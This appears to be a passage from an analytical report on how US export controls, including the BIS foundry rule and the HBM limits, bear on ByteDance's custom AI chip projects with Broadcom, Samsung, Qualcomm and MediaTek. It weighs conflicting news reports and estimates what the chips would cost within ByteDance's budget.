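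The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to BIS that the announcement had left it unclear whether TSMC could export unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. He said such exports had supplied Huawei with millions of dies, and he asked BIS to state that the rule remained in effect. In mid-2026 the law firm Miller & Chevalier wrote in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) that it did. The question mattered less for a chip going to ByteDance in Beijing, because the older licence requirement for China did not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule.

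The November 2026 rule removed any remaining doubt by amending the presumption, and it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its summary that it was reducing the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places that need a licence for advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depends on where they or their ultimate parents are based. A design that counted as ByteDance's own would be an obvious target of this change.

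In South Korea, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) described the amendment as sharply cutting back a "fast track" that used approved packagers. According to 이, the amendment was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, and it could hurt Samsung's foundry business. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still revise the details.

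### A chip designed by both ByteDance and Broadcom

Suppose ByteDance set the chip's architecture and Broadcom turned it into a finished layout. The January 2025 text clearly requires TSMC to start by presuming that the chip is controlled, because 5nm is well below the 16/14nm node. Broadcom's figures could overcome that presumption if Broadcom was the designer, because it is on the approved list, but ByteDance's could not. Having a Chinese customer would not prevent Broadcom from making the attestation.

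It is less certain that Broadcom was the designer in the legal sense. BIS added five definitions in the rule, including ones for foundries and packaging companies, but none for "designer", and it did not explain what happens when two companies share the work. The US chip industry's trade association also had questions about the foundry provisions, which it sent to BIS that March (SIA, 2025).

There is a good case for treating Broadcom as the designer. It would produce the layout, hand it to the foundry and know the chip's speed and die area. BIS wrote that companies cannot attest to the performance of chips they have not designed, which suggests that it wanted the attestation to come from whoever knows the chip's performance. BIS was also responding to customers that misrepresent their chips, and it chose an approved designer's attestation as the remedy.

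The argument for treating ByteDance as a designer is that it would largely have fixed the chip's TPP if it had decided how many calculating units the chip contained and how they worked. Treating Broadcom as the only designer would then let a company barred from the list use the approval of a company on it. BIS wrote that it wanted to make it much harder for Chinese companies to get controlled chips by ordering through others, but it was concerned there with intermediaries that lie about a chip's specifications. An accurate attestation for a chip below the limits would not cause that harm.

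Broadcom's role therefore seems sufficient if it did the physical design and could verify the performance figures, but doubtful if it only passed on ByteDance's figures. A careful foundry would probably ask BIS before relying on a contested reading of the rule. Broadcom would also have reason to be cautious, because if it made a false statement about one Chinese customer's chip, it could lose the approved status it uses for all its other customers.

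### Sending the design to ByteDance

Broadcom would also have to send files to ByteDance during the project. The foundry presumption doesn't apply to these files, because it binds only foundries and packaging companies, so Broadcom would classify the design data by the chip's actual performance.

Design data for a chip outside 3A090 would not be subject to the licence requirement for 3A090 technology, but Broadcom would still have to check the data against the rest of the control list. For a chip inside 3A090, the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception would not help. It lets companies share controlled chips and technology with private firms for development and production, but it excludes firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rules for design data are thus more settled than the question of who designed the chip, but they require Broadcom to predict the chip's final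 performance early, because engineers exchange design data long before there is a datasheet.

### The controls on high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 BIS added HBM to the control list as paragraph c of 3A090. Sending China any HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre requires a licence. A stack that covers 100 mm² exceeds this limit if it transfers more than 200 gigabytes per second. According to Cleary Gottlieb, BIS said that all HBM stacks then in production exceeded the limit.

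The December control on HBM does not cover memory in the same package as a processor if the package's main function is processing. TSMC could therefore mount HBM beside a ByteDance processor in Taiwan, and the finished product would be subject to the limits for processors. But ByteDance would need a licence for the HBM to buy it separately and have a Chinese company add it to the processors. This requirement made ByteDance more dependent on foreign packaging.

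### The report that the project had ended

In March 2025, TweakTown reported the cancellation in a headline, along with a loss of $2 billion to $3 billion for Broadcom. It credited "Korean media" but named no Korean outlet or article. Its quotations come from two X posts by a pseudonymous user, @Jukanlosreve, and the report cannot be traced further.

The posts also don't fully support the headline. The first says that Broadcom's ByteDance project had been "suspended", which leaves open a later restart. It also describes a wider decline in Chinese orders for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, including large cuts by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head. It attributes the decline to tighter US controls on chip designs with HBM. The second post gives the $2 billion to $3 billion figure as Broadcom's estimated loss from "the TikTok ban", the US law that required ByteDance to sell the app's American business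 or close it. TweakTown combined the app ban with the halt to the chip project, though they are separate matters.

Some details in the second post are doubtful. It ranks Amazon's cloud business as Broadcom's second-largest ASIC customer and ByteDance as the third, but the rumours that Moorhead passed on in 2024 put Meta, not Amazon, alongside Google.

A suspension is still plausible because TSMC's halt had covered 5nm AI designs since November 2024 and the foundry rule had been in effect for about two months. The first post's explanation is only partly right. Using HBM does not make a chip subject to the foundry rule's controls, and TSMC could still have shipped one if Broadcom had attested that it was below the limits. If the project did stop, the design may have been too powerful to qualify, or one of the companies may have decided that the remaining risk was too great.

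Analysts continued to name ByteDance as a Broadcom customer. In September 2025 Broadcom announced more than $10 billion of AI orders from a fourth accelerator customer, and analysts cited in the press believed the first three were Google, Meta and ByteDance. Broadcom does not usually name these customers, so this was an informed guess.

Their view would fit with a suspended 5nm project if Broadcom was still supplying the older 7nm processor. But TSMC's halt also covered 7nm designs, so that supply would have needed US permission, a new attestation or chips already in stock. The foundry rule kept some exemptions that BIS had granted from earlier restrictions, but nobody has reported one for ByteDance. Alternatively, the analysts may have left an old name on their lists.

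The 2026 survey by Tom's Hardware still lists ByteDance as a customer, but that doesn't show whether the project is still active. As of December 2026, neither company has confirmed that the project ended.

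## ByteDance's later chip projects with Samsung, Qualcomm and MediaTek

By 2026 reporters were covering several other ByteDance chip projects instead of the Broadcom chip. Some involve AI accelerators, and others involve central processing units (CPUs) or video processing units (VPUs). A CPU runs ordinary programs and coordinates the other chips in a server. A VPU compresses and decompresses video, which ByteDance does constantly for TikTok and Douyin.

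| First reported | Chip | Main job | Outside partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | SeedChip | AI inference | Samsung, as manufacturer |
| May 2026 | Qualcomm ASICs | Running AI agents | Qualcomm, as supplier |
| May 2026 | A finished ByteDance design | Not stated | Qualcomm, to bring it to production |
| May 2026 | ByteDance CPU | General server work | Unnamed at first, later Qualcomm |
| May 2026 | A chip similar to those of the US designer Groq | AI inference | InnoStar, for memory |
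| June 2026 | VPU | Processing video | Qualcomm, as designer |
| October 2026 | MediaTek ASICs | Data-centre computing | MediaTek, as supplier |

Some of these rows may describe the same chip, but ByteDance has the staff for several projects at once. Chen's *ByteDance expands chip team to 1,000, advancing four major design lines* cited a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's chip team had passed 1,000 people.

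### SeedChip and the talks with Samsung

On 11 February 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance was developing an inference accelerator, codenamed SeedChip, and negotiating with Samsung to manufacture it (carried by Aaj TV as *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say*, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter described the project and the talks, and said ByteDance aimed to receive sample chips by the end of March. One of them and a third person said it planned to make at least 100,000 chips in 2026. One source gave a higher figure of up to 350,000, to be reached gradually.

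One source also said the talks covered access to memory chips, which were in very short supply. This would explain the choice of Samsung, which makes memory and also runs a foundry, so a single agreement could have eased two shortages.

Wafer processing takes three to four months, so the chip would have had to tape out by about December 2025 for samples to be ready at the end of March. Yet ByteDance was still negotiating with Samsung in February. Samsung may have agreed to a small trial run before the two companies settled terms for volume production, or another foundry may have made the samples. The March date may also have been a goal rather than a firm schedule.

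A ByteDance spokesperson said, without elaborating, that the information about its in-house chip project was "inaccurate". The spokesperson seems to have been disputing the details more than the existence of a project, and ByteDance had already acknowledged in September 2024 that it had chip projects. Samsung declined to comment.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported that the samples arrived or that production began, and the indirect evidence is weak. Around the end of May, Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance is reportedly developing its own custom AI CPUs* described SeedChip as still expected to tape out and enter mass production in 2026, which would mean there were no samples in March. But the article also called SeedChip a project ByteDance started with TSMC in 2024, a link Reuters did not make. In June, Beijing Bulletin's *Samsung foundry rebound gathers pace on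 AI chip wins* listed Nvidia, Tesla and Apple among Samsung's customers but not ByteDance, though such a list might omit a confidential order. The article also reported that Samsung's advanced production lines were running at full capacity, so ByteDance would have had to compete for space on them.

Reuters' sources did not give SeedChip's process node or computing power, or say that it would comply with US rules. The foundry rule applies to Samsung as well as TSMC. If ByteDance alone designed the chip, no approved designer could vouch for it, and Samsung would probably have had to rely on the transistor count to ship it without a licence. That route suits a small chip with a TPP below 1,600.

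### Qualcomm: a deal according to Bloomberg, talks according to Reuters

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that Qualcomm, the US company best known for smartphone chips, had agreed to supply ByteDance with millions of ASICs. According to Quartz's *ByteDance is set to procure millions of Qualcomm ASICs*, the chips would support ByteDance's AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. A separate source told Bloomberg that Qualcomm would also help ByteDance produce a chip it had already finished designing. Qualcomm declined to comment and ByteDance did not reply.

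The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design* described these as two parts of one agreement and forecast that deliveries would increase through 2026 and 2027. In the first part, Qualcomm sells chips to ByteDance, while in the second, ByteDance owns the design and pays for help with manufacturing. Neither account identifies the foundry or the purpose of the finished design. The design could have been SeedChip, since ByteDance would have needed a finished design to get samples by March, but no published source makes that connection.

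A month later, Reuters' *Qualcomm in talks to provide custom chip-design services to ByteDance, sources say* cited four people who said Qualcomm was in talks to provide chip-design services to ByteDance. Three said the talks were about designing custom chips, and two said the chips would use technology from AlphaWave Semi, a specialist in high-speed connections that Qualcomm had bought in 2025. Three sources said the outcome was uncertain and that ByteDance might choose other partners. Neither Qualcomm nor ByteDance responded to Reuters.

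Both accounts could be right if Bloomberg was describing a supply contract and Reuters a separate design job. They are harder to reconcile if they concern the same chips, because Bloomberg reported an agreement a month before Reuters' sources said there was none. Bloomberg's October story about MediaTek, as retold in Chinese in DoNews's *消息称字节跳动洽谈采购联发科 AI 芯片用于数据中心* (2026), still referred to an agreement with Qualcomm for millions of AI chips. Neither company has confirmed a contract, and there are no public reports of deliveries.

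Only one of Reuters' four sources said what kind of chip was under discussion, mentioning VPUs and a target of starting mass production by the end of 2026. A new design could hardly meet that date, because after talks in June the companies would have needed a tapeout by about September and first samples without serious faults. The target is more believable if much of the design already existed, which would fit Bloomberg's account of a finished ByteDance chip. It would also fit a September 2025 Reuters story in which Potkin and Mo reported that ByteDance's chip work already included video decoding. But a VPU is a different product from an ASIC that runs AI agents, so the VPU report does not confirm the order for millions of accelerators.

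### The CPU

ByteDance has a separate reason to want its own CPUs, which do much of the work when an AI agent searches for information, runs code or calls other programs between uses of the model. On 28 May 2026, Mo and Potkin reported for Reuters that ByteDance was developing CPUs for its own data centres, citing three people familiar with the matter. Two of them said that ByteDance's current suppliers, Intel and AMD, had recently been raising prices by 10% to 35% a quarter.

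The sources said ByteDance was pursuing two designs, one based on the architecture of the British company Arm and the other on RISC-V, an open standard. ByteDance had approached several outside partners to help with the design and to secure foundry capacity. One source said the project was at an early stage. ByteDance did not respond to a request for comment.

A month later, Chen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* that one of the partners was Qualcomm, which was helping to speed up development and obtain foundry capacity. Three people said that ByteDance aimed to finish the design by early 2027 at the latest and start mass production in the second half of that year. One of them said ByteDance had been using an early version internally since late 2025, so the Reuters source who spoke of an early stage may have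 meant only the new generation.

If the early version exists, ByteDance has at least one working processor of its own, though it doesn't replace Nvidia's accelerators. Reuters has been inconsistent about what ByteDance has already produced. In September 2025, Potkin and Mo wrote that the chips ByteDance had released could handle only inference. Five months later, Reuters reported in its SeedChip story that the company had yet to launch a chip. The discrepancy may be because the first story included chips for internal use and the second included only those announced to the public.

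### How later coverage mixed the chips together

In July, *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026) presented the project as an AI accelerator that would rival Nvidia "within months". According to its summary, Qualcomm was helping to secure foundry capacity, a detail from the CPU report. A CPU works alongside accelerators, so ByteDance would still need Nvidia's chips or substitutes for them.

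Tom's Hardware had made a different mistake in May, when it described the CPU as inspired by Groq's chips, a description that applies to another ByteDance project. Liu and Osawa's *China’s ByteDance Developing New AI Chips Like Those from Nvidia Partner Groq* had cited three people who said that ByteDance was developing an inference chip structured like Groq's processors, which run AI models at low cost. ByteDance was working with the Chinese start-up InnoStar to build the start-up's memory technology into the chip, which Tom's Hardware suggested could remove the need for scarce HBM. ByteDance's Singapore company Picoheart had bought 9.5% of InnoStar in 2024.

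### The MediaTek talks

On 15 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was close to an agreement to buy custom ASICs for its data centres from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that, like Qualcomm, makes most of its money from smartphone chips. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Manoj, 2026, *ByteDance nears chip supply deal with MediaTek for data centres*). According to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026), the companies had not finalised the agreement or disclosed a volume, and ByteDance could become MediaTek's second-largest ASIC customer after Google.

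No signed contract had been reported by early December. According to these retellings, Bloomberg's unnamed sources did not identify a foundry or say whether the chips were for training or inference. MediaTek does not own a factory for such chips, so it would need TSMC or another foundry to make them.

MediaTek has good reason to want the order. According to DoNews, it expected about $2 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026 and aimed for 15% of an $80 billion market in 2027, or $12 billion. That sixfold increase would be difficult without another very large customer.

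### Whether the Qualcomm and MediaTek chips are lawful

News reports described both arrangements as legal. According to Quartz's summary of Bloomberg's May report, foundries such as TSMC would have no regulatory problem as long as the chips stayed within the permitted computing performance. DoNews similarly wrote of the MediaTek arrangement that US rules allow such partnerships if the AI computing power that Chinese companies buy does not exceed a certain threshold.

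The limits in 3A090 apply to each chip, although the second wording could suggest a cap on ByteDance's total purchases. A million chips, each with a TPP just under 2,400, would have the same total TPP as about 150,000 H100s. ByteDance could buy all of them without a licence under 3A090 if each chip also met the density limit. The order Bloomberg described was for millions of chips. Critics of the thresholds have warned about this kind of pooling.

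The claim also leaves out the foundry rule. Under that rule, advanced-node chips are presumed to be controlled, which would cover even a CPU or VPU. Qualcomm and MediaTek can overcome the presumption for chips they design because both are approved designers. ByteDance can't, which may be partly why it went to them.

The finished ByteDance design is harder to assess. The Next Web wrote that ByteDance was engineering it to stay inside the same thresholds as Qualcomm's ASICs. If Qualcomm did the physical design, its position would be much like Broadcom's in 2024. If Qualcomm only took the completed files to a foundry, its approval might not count, in which case the chip would have to qualify by its transistor count.

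Nobody has published the computing power or die area of any of these chips, so outsiders cannot check the claim that they are legal. Even if the chips are below the thresholds, the US government could still restrict them, as it did Nvidia's H20.

Neither BIS nor Congress appears to have responded publicly to the Qualcomm or MediaTek reports, though lawmakers have been active on related questions. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* covered a House member's call for the Commerce Department to enforce the foundry rule so that chipmakers check their customers properly. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) described demands in November for investigations of Nvidia, tighter limits on chip exports and closer oversight of the department. The focus on Nvidia is understandable, since an H200 has more than six times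 the TPP of a chip just under 2,400.

The November 2026 BIS rule, which came a month after the MediaTek report, left the route through approved designers open but narrowed the alternatives. ByteDance therefore has more reason to let a company like Qualcomm or MediaTek do the design work.

### The chip staff in Singapore

Three people told Reuters for its September 2025 story that ByteDance chip design workers, many of them based in Beijing or Shanghai, had unexpectedly learned that they were part of a Singapore unit. Two of the sources said the workers found out when ByteDance moved them into a new group on its internal messaging platform. The sources did not name the unit, and Reuters could not determine how many people it included. ByteDance did not respond to Reuters.

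Reuters suggested that the arrangement might help ByteDance deal with US-China tensions while it sought advanced chip technology. A Singapore company might find it easier to sign contracts with foreign suppliers. But it would still be subject to the controls on advanced chips, because both the licence requirement and the bar on approved or authorized status depend on where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Sending controlled design data to an engineer in Beijing would also be an export to China, even if a Singapore company employed that engineer.

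Reuters also stated that ByteDance was not outsourcing chip manufacturing to TSMC at that time. This is consistent with the March 2025 claim that the Broadcom project had stopped, and suggests that the 5nm chip had not reached production by September. ByteDance could still have bought TSMC-made chips from Broadcom, because Broadcom would then have been TSMC's customer.

### ByteDance's chip budget and the share of custom chips

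One of Reuters' sources for the SeedChip story said ByteDance planned to spend more than 160 billion yuan ($22 billion) on AI-related procurement in 2026. More than half would go to Nvidia chips, including the H200, and to the in-house chip. The source did not say how much would go to each.

*ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May that ByteDance had raised its capital spending for the year and was giving Chinese AI chips a larger share of it. Feng linked the increase partly to rising memory prices, so some of the extra money would not buy extra computing power. Quartz put the new budget for AI infrastructure at 200 billion yuan ($29.4 billion).

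By August, ByteDance was considering $70 billion in capital spending for 2026, more than double the 2025 total, and had discussed $100 billion for 2027. These figures come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, as reported by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). They include data centres and other infrastructure as well as chips, so they can't be compared directly with the February procurement plan. ByteDance was also seeking a $20 billion loan, for which banks had offered more than $30 billion.

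It is unclear how much of its Nvidia budget ByteDance could spend. According to a letter the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published in November, H200s for Chinese buyers travel from Taiwan through the US, where the government collects its 25% as an import tariff. China also posed obstacles. Tom's Hardware reported that Beijing had banned H200 purchases, and Nvidia's chief executive said the company's market share in China had effectively fallen to zero. No public figure shows how many H200s ByteDance received in 2026.

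Chinese suppliers could fill part of the gap. In June, Reuters' *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026) cited two people who said ByteDance was in talks to buy from the Shanghai company. They expected Iluvatar CoreX to ship at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026, mostly for inference. That would make it ByteDance's third major domestic GPU supplier, after Huawei and Cambricon. ByteDance was also considering Baidu's Kunlunxin chips. Analysts cited in Liu's *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* (2026) saw Iluvatar CoreX as the best placed of the second-tier Chinese chipmakers.

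ByteDance also uses Chinese chips for training. In December, Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* reported that the company had used them to complete pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its Seed-OSS models.

The brokerage Huatai Securities estimated an average price of 12,000 yuan, or about $1,775, for Iluvatar CoreX's inference chips. At that price, 50,000 of them would cost 600 million yuan, or 0.3% of a 200 billion yuan budget.

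Nobody has reported a price for ByteDance's custom chips, but a rough range runs from Huatai's estimate up to the price of about $10,000 per chip in ByteDance's 2024 order for H20s. The percentages below are shares of the $29.4 billion budget.

| Order | At $1,775 a chip | At $10,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 SeedChips | $0.18 billion (0.6%) | $1 billion (3.4%) |
| 350,000 SeedChips | $0.62 billion (2.1%) | $3.5 billion (12%) |
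| 2 million Qualcomm ASICs | $3.6 billion (12%) | $20 billion (68%) |

On these assumptions, SeedChip would have been a small part of ByteDance's spending in 2026, even at the higher price and volume. The Qualcomm order could have been much larger. "Millions" of chips means at least two million, but deliveries would be spread over at least two years. At a million chips a year, the order would account for between 2.5% and 14% of ByteDance's total capital spending if that spending reached $70 billion.

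SeedChip's share of computing power could be smaller still. If each chip had a TPP just below 2,400, then 100,000 of them would equal about 15,000 H200s. There is no volume figure for the MediaTek chips, but if ByteDance provided a quarter of the $12 billion that MediaTek hopes to earn from data-centre chips in 2027, it would spend $3 billion, or 3% of the $100 billion it has discussed spending that year.

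*ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) reported that ByteDance was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year by 2030 on substrates, the small boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of a server. That is equal to half of its reported AI infrastructure budget for 2026. A company that bought only finished chips would have little reason to buy substrates itself, so the plan, if the report is accurate, implies that ByteDance expects to have custom chips packaged in very large numbers.
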